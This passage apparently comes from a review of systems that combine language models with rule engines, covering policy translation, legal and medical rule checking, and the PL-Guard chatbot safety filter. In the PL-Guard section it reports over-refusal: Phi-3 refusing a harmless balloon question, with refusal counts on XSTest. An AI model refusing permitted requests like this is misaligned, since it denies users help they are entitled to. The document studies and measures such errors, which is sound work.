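Handschuh and colleagues give an example sentence from an expenses policy: "A claim above 500 francs needs a receipt." A sound translation would be "If a claim's total is more than 500 francs, then the claim needs a receipt." Suppose an employee writes, "The hotel came to 480 francs, and the taxi was another 45." The total is 525 francs, so the claim needs a receipt. Either error could lead the system to the opposite conclusion.

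| | No error | Case misread | Policy mistranslated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Receipt if the total is above 500 | Receipt if the total is above 500 | Receipt if any single expense is above 500 |
| Facts taken from the letter | Total of 525 | Total of 480 | Expenses of 480 and 45 |
| Conclusion | Receipt needed | No receipt needed | No receipt needed |

If the model overlooks the taxi in the letter, the trace still contains the correct rule, the figure 480 and a genuine quotation about the hotel. The trace holds only what the model reported, so a reviewer would have to open the letter to find the mistake.

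If the model has mistranslated the policy, every fact in the trace is true, so rereading the letter would not reveal the error. The reviewer would have to compare the rule with the policy, which is easy only if the system stores the original sentence beside the rule. This error also does more damage than the misreading, because the mistranslated rule exempts every claim made up of many small expenses. The misreading affects one letter, though the model may misread others like it.

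The two errors can also cancel out. If the model added up the expenses and reported a single expense of 525 francs, the mistranslated rule would correctly require a receipt. A test that scored only the conclusions would count this as a success, just as it would for the networks that learned to swap 0 and 1.

### Translating a policy into rules

FrameX, the rule engine that Handschuh and colleagues use, describes things by classes and slots, much as KEE did. In one experiment, they had a language model draft a rule from a policy sentence and a list of permitted terms, and a checker tested each draft on six cases withheld from the model. In three of the five runs, the first draft passed every case. In the other two, the rule passed after one repair to its punctuation.

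The wording of error messages strongly affected such repairs. The model fixed the rule at the first request in 5 of 10 runs when the checker reported only that it had expected a semicolon, and in 10 of 10 when the message explained what to change.

In the program that Handschuh and colleagues print for the sentence about receipts, a claim has a single slot called "amount", so no draft could confuse the total with a single expense. But the list of terms does not define "amount" as the total, so the model that later reads the letter has to decide whether it is. A restricted vocabulary can therefore move an ambiguity from the translation step to the reading step.

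Passing the test cases does not prove that a rule is right, as Handschuh and colleagues acknowledge. A rule that wrongly required a receipt for claims of "at least 500 francs" would pass unless one of the cases was for exactly 500. *interwhen* (2026), a framework for checking models while they reason, defines two properties that a good translation needs. It is *sound* if each piece of checking code agrees with its rule on all inputs, and *complete* if every rule in the policy has code that covers it. The framework also has the language model produce a map of which checks to run in which situations, and even a correct check has no effect if the map leaves it out.

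Missing rules are especially hard to find because there is no incorrect text to notice. Handschuh and colleagues had language models review rule sets from which they had removed a rule. With 64 rules, the models noticed the gap in only 3 of 10 sets, and never when the same logic was in program code or a prompt. Models did much better at the narrower task of comparing the decisions that a rule change had altered with the stated reasons for the change. They found the planted contradiction in 29 of 30 reviews, although the changes were short and the contradictions obvious.

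*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) combines both kinds of review. A language model translates an agent's instructions into Cedar, a language for authorisation policies. A parser rejects drafts with syntax errors, contradictions or rules that have no effect, and a second language model then checks whether the draft means the same as the instructions. The rule about single expenses is formally valid, so it would pass the parser. Only the second model could catch the error, and it might misinterpret the policy in the same way as the first.

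Amazon's Bedrock service for AI models includes a commercial version of policy translation called Automated Reasoning checks. According to *VERAFI* (2025), it implements a method in which a model turns a written policy into structured rules, each with a formula and a plain-language version. *VERAFI* applies the same method to finance, but it puts the formulas and their plain-language versions into an agent's prompt as guidance. It does not check the agent's output against them afterwards, so the rules remain readable but are not enforced.

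A plain-language version of each rule helps a reviewer only if it matches the formula. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) found that language models fluently explained policies on who may use what in a cloud computing system, but could not reason about them precisely, even when a model worked from its own explanation.

Their remedy was a tool that derives an exact description of the requests a policy allows and has a language model simplify it. The tool then measures how closely the two descriptions agree, and keeps the exact one if agreement falls below a threshold. In the hardest part of a task where people reviewed policy changes, they were right 39% of the time without the tool and 93% with it. Most of these reviewers could not tell from the explicit rules alone what an edit would do.

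### Checking official explanations against the law

A language model can also translate both the rules and the text being checked against them. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, examined CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme. OpenAI's o1 translated the programme's regulations into logic, then the reasons counties had given applicants for their decisions. A solver tested whether the regulations, reasons, facts and decision could all be true together.

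In one case, San Diego County had stopped benefits for a one-person household because its income was too high. The household had earned $728.11 and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, a total of $2,678.41 against a limit of $2,082. Households with incomes above the limit are not eligible, so the solver found no contradiction. When the researchers changed only the decision, to "eligible", the solver found a contradiction and identified the regulation involved.

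The researchers did the same with 50 cases, each in its original and reversed form, and the solver gave the expected verdict about 98% of the time. It was less accurate at identifying the exact regulations at issue, with F1 scores from 51% for income cases to 83% for citizenship cases.

Reversing the decision produces an obvious error, though. A more realistic error would be stopping benefits for a household with an income of only $1,900. With the formulas the paper prints for this case, the solver would again find no contradiction, because the rule gives one ground for refusal but does not make everyone below the limit eligible, since there are other requirements. To catch this mistake, the translation would also have to record as a fact the county's claim that the income exceeded the limit.

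Because o1 translated both the regulation and the county's letter, it could also misunderstand a legal term in the same way in both. The two formulas would then agree, and the solver would not detect the mistake.

### Knowledge bases for experts to correct

Language models could also draft an expert system's knowledge base. In *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026) had models write knowledge bases in Prolog for experts to correct. Their program prompts a model about a topic such as Plato, stores the concepts and relations it returns, and then prompts it about each new concept.

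To measure accuracy, they generated knowledge bases on 25 topics in history, literature and philosophy, took ten random lines from each and compared them with reference works. Claude Sonnet 3.7 got 248 of the 250 lines right, and GPT-4.1 got 249. Both scores are high, but the topics were famous ones, such as Kant and the French Revolution, and some lines were hard to get wrong because the program records every concept it finds as "related to" the one it came from. They did not count what the models left out.

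An automatic comparison with Wikidata, a public database, at first confirmed only 36 of 76 facts. Most of the apparent contradictions were errors in the comparison, which had, for example, looked up a 1948 film of *Hamlet* instead of Shakespeare's play. After correcting for such errors, Garrido-Merchán and Puente put the accuracy at 60 out of 62. Even a true and readable statement like "Shakespeare wrote Hamlet" doesn't specify which *Hamlet* the symbol refers to.

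Nearly all of this output consists of facts. Its "implies" relation links the names of two concepts and is not an if-then rule that Prolog could apply to a new case. The experiment therefore shows little about whether models can write the kind of rule used in MYCIN or XCON.

It does show that drafting has become cheap. By their estimate, drafting about 25,000 facts takes an hour and costs $10.50. An expert checking them at the rate once estimated for Cyc's rules, about twenty an hour, would need 1,250 hours. Simple facts should be faster to check than rules, but few organisations would check all of them.

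### Rules over uncertain readings

Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, tested the reading step with a policy that people had already put into rules. Their system checks a chatbot's answers as follows:

1. The chatbot, Microsoft's Phi-3, drafts an answer to the user's request.
2. The program asks Phi-3 whether each predicate is true, such as "the answer refuses the request". It takes the probabilities that Phi-3 gives to the words "True" and "False" and rescales them to add up to 1.
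3. ProbLog, a version of Prolog in which facts can have probabilities, calculates how probable each rule's conclusion is.
4. If a rule about harmful answers scores above 0.5, the program recommends refusing or rewriting. If none does but a rule about needless refusals scores above 0.5, it recommends answering. Otherwise it recommends keeping the draft.
5. Phi-3 writes the final answer with the recommendation in its prompt.

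One user asked how to blow up a balloon, and Phi-3 refused. The program gave a probability of 0.867 that the draft was a refusal and 0.621 that the request was harmless despite its alarming words. Multiplying the two gives a probability of about 0.54 that the refusal was needless. This was above the threshold, so the program recommended answering, and Phi-3 did.

The researchers used XSTest, a benchmark with 250 harmless requests that may sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones. They compared PL-Guard with Phi-3 alone, Phi-3 given the policy in its prompt, and Phi-3 judging its own draft against the policy and then revising it. A different model, Qwen3.5, scored the answers.

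| System | Harmless requests refused or limited | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 alone | 5 of 250 | 44 of 200 |
| Policy in the prompt | 83 of 250 | 0 of 200 |
| Phi-3 as judge | 13 of 250 | 12 of 200 |
| PL-Guard | 36 of 250 | 1 of 200 |

Compared with the judge, PL-Guard prevented 11 more harmful answers and refused 23 more harmless requests. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious the harmful answers were. The result does not show that the rules caused the difference, because each system appears at only one level of strictness, and a judge with stricter instructions might have done equally well.

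More detailed rules helped up to a point. With 4 predicates, PL-Guard answered 4 harmful requests and refused 41 harmless ones. The table shows the figures for 16 predicates, and increasing the number to 24 changed neither figure. People wrote all these policies with help from GPT-5.5 and checked them by hand, so the experiment did not test automatic translation.

In a second trace, where the reading was in doubt, a user asked how to get another person's official record. XSTest classes this request as harmful, but PL-Guard estimated a probability of 0.060 that it was harmful and 0.107 that the draft gave harmful instructions. The combined score was 0.006, so the program kept the draft. The final answer sent the user to the appropriate government office.

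Chatterji and colleagues blame the model's reading, because the rules were applied correctly to the numbers they received. They suggest adding predicates for records about third parties and for whether the user has permission. But they concede that the answer was arguably safe and the benchmark's label doubtful. They could use the trace to narrow the dispute to two numbers, but someone still had to decide what "harmful" should mean.

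A rule can fail to trigger even when each of its conditions is probably true, because the threshold applies to their combined score. Suppose the program assigns a probability of 70% to the request seeking help with a crime and 70% to the answer giving the steps. The combined score is 0.49, which is below the threshold, so the harmful answer stays. Rules with more conditions are even harder to trigger. Chatterji and colleagues also warn that the probabilities are uncalibrated, meaning that predicates with a score of 0.7 need not be true 70% of the time.

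PL-Guard's rules are not binding either, since Phi-3's final answer does not have to follow the recommendation. Because Phi-3 also assesses its own drafts, PL-Guard partly fits a failure pattern that Handschuh and colleagues call "Self-Judge", in which a model makes an error and also misjudges it.

### Fixed rules for cancer risk

*EndoGov* (Dai, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses rules to sort patients with cancer of the lining of the womb into risk groups. Medical guidelines define four groups, and some findings override others. For example, EndoGov's rules put a tumour with a mutation in the gene POLE in the low-risk group even if it looks aggressive under the microscope. A neural network that weighs all the evidence together can misclassify these patients, because the mutation is rare and the tumour's appearance is striking.

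EndoGov has separate components for tissue images, molecular data and clinical records, and each fills in a structured report. It then applies twelve rules to these reports. Seven are fixed overrides ranked by priority, and the other five cover more ordinary cases. GPT-4o helps decide only the cases that remain unclear.

The main test used records of 541 patients from the Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection. An override decided the group for 279 of these patients. For patients covered by an override, the last column of the table gives the share that each system put in the wrong group.

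| System | Patients in the right group | Overrides broken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 46.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-4o, then overrides | 52.9% | 0% |
| Rules alone | 80.0% | 0.9% |
| Rules and a simple statistical model | 88.4% | 0% |
| TransMME, the best neural network | 90.4% | 6.4% |
| EndoGov | 94.3% | 0.9% |

Applying the overrides after GPT-4o decided was enough to eliminate violations, but it did little for patients no override covered. EndoGov's advantage over the simpler systems came mostly from those patients. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with each of two open models, accuracy fell to 88.2% and 79.1%, while the rate of override violations stayed the same. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model might do much better alone.

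Readers of the paper can tell the two kinds of error apart. EndoGov's broken overrides all came from two patients with an abnormal p53 gene. The guidelines make an exception for some early tumours of this type, and the program applied it where it should not have. The mistake was in the rules as written, and it occurred with all three language models.

Misreadings were more common. In an audit of 212 patients whose tumours had a POLE mutation or abnormal p53, the molecular component missed the finding in 11. Six of the 11 were still placed in the right group, leaving five errors. The audit reports no errors in the rules, but only because it excluded 12 borderline patients, including the two with the misapplied exception.

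EndoGov put 98.6% of the 365 patients with direct DNA results in the right group. For the other 176, it had to infer the tumour type from gene activity, and its accuracy fell to 85.2%. The drop is not quite a fair measure of the advantage of checking stored data, because the risk of these 176 patients was harder to determine in any case. None of their tumours had any of the three molecular markers, so their risk depended on a combination of other findings.

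Dai and colleagues then ran EndoGov unchanged on 95 patients from another collection. It put 84.2% in the right risk group, compared with 68.4% for a simple statistical model and at most 31% for neural networks trained on the first collection. The correct answers for these patients came from the same guidelines as EndoGov's rules, so the test shows that the program could still follow the guidelines on new data, but not that the guidelines' risk groups were right for those patients. The test also could not detect a misinterpretation of the guidelines shared by the rules and the answers.

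In all 15 errors in this second test, the program misclassified a tumour with abnormal p53 as one with no specific molecular profile, so the override for high risk did not apply. As a result, it placed 14 of the 27 high-risk patients in a lower group. The trace for such a patient would contain a tumour type, a rule that fits it and a plausible risk group, but not the abnormal p53 that should have triggered the override.

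As a precaution, the program could decide only the cases where an override applies and send all other patients to a doctor. In the second collection, this would have caught all 15 errors but left the program deciding for only 18% of patients.

### When a model alone did as well

Several of the experiments by Handschuh and colleagues compared a model that applied rules from its prompt with a model that worked alongside a rule engine. The researchers fixed the designs and success criteria before running the main studies. However, most of the cases were synthetic, and most of the models came from one family.

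| Task | Model alone | Model with rule engine |
|---|---|---|
| Intake interview, up to 48 questions | At least 58 of 60 right | 60 of 60 |
| Intake interview, 64 questions | 39 of 60 right | All right |
| Intake interview, 96 questions | 31 of 60 right | All right |
| Extracting facts with a small open model | 60% right | 45% right |
| Telephone triage, first version | 274 of 280 right | 243 of 280 |
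| Telephone triage, after one correction | No significant difference | 278 of 280 |

In the interviews, the rules determined which question came next and what followed from the answers, so the model had to handle only one question at a time. The rules made no measurable difference in interviews of up to 48 questions. In longer interviews, the model alone made 50 errors, 45 of them unsafe. After the provider's discount for repeated input, the two approaches cost about the same at 64 and 96 questions.

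On a clean set of five documents, the model alone was right in all 12 runs. It cost 0.28 cents a case, compared with 0.72 cents with the rule engine, and took a third of the time. A company with a few simple rules and clear documents could reasonably do without a rule engine, unless it needed a record of how each decision was made.

The rule engine was most useful for questions that required a complete list. Across 100 agreements in 376 documents, a model working at low effort produced no exact lists in six attempts. When the model extracted the facts first and the rules compiled the lists, all ten answers were correct. Extraction cost 43.6 cents, while asking the model directly cost 1.2 cents a question. If querying the rules is almost free, the extraction pays for itself after about 36 questions.

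The small open model did worse with the rules because they required an exact quotation for each fact. It often had the right value but could not copy the words accurately. Relaxing the requirement would let in more correct facts, but also more invented ones.

The triage experiment is the best evidence that traces help. The system with rules initially made 37 errors on simulated callers, while the model alone made 6. From the recorded verdicts and reasons, the researchers found that all 37 had a single cause, in the part where a model judged the callers' answers. After they corrected it in one place, the system got 278 of 280 calls right, and 199 of 200 calls from new callers. Here, the misreading was visible in the trace because the model had recorded a reason with each verdict and the researchers knew the right answer for every caller.

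Rules and a model can also check the same case independently, and the stricter verdict applies. Handschuh and colleagues report, but did not rerun, a hackathon team's test of this approach. Of 300 synthetic invoices that nobody should pay, the model alone paid 178 and the coded checks alone paid 89. Together they paid none, but they held back 7 of 200 legitimate invoices, compared with 2 for the model alone. On another set, which the team ran blind before adding some of the checks, the combination still paid 29 of 600.
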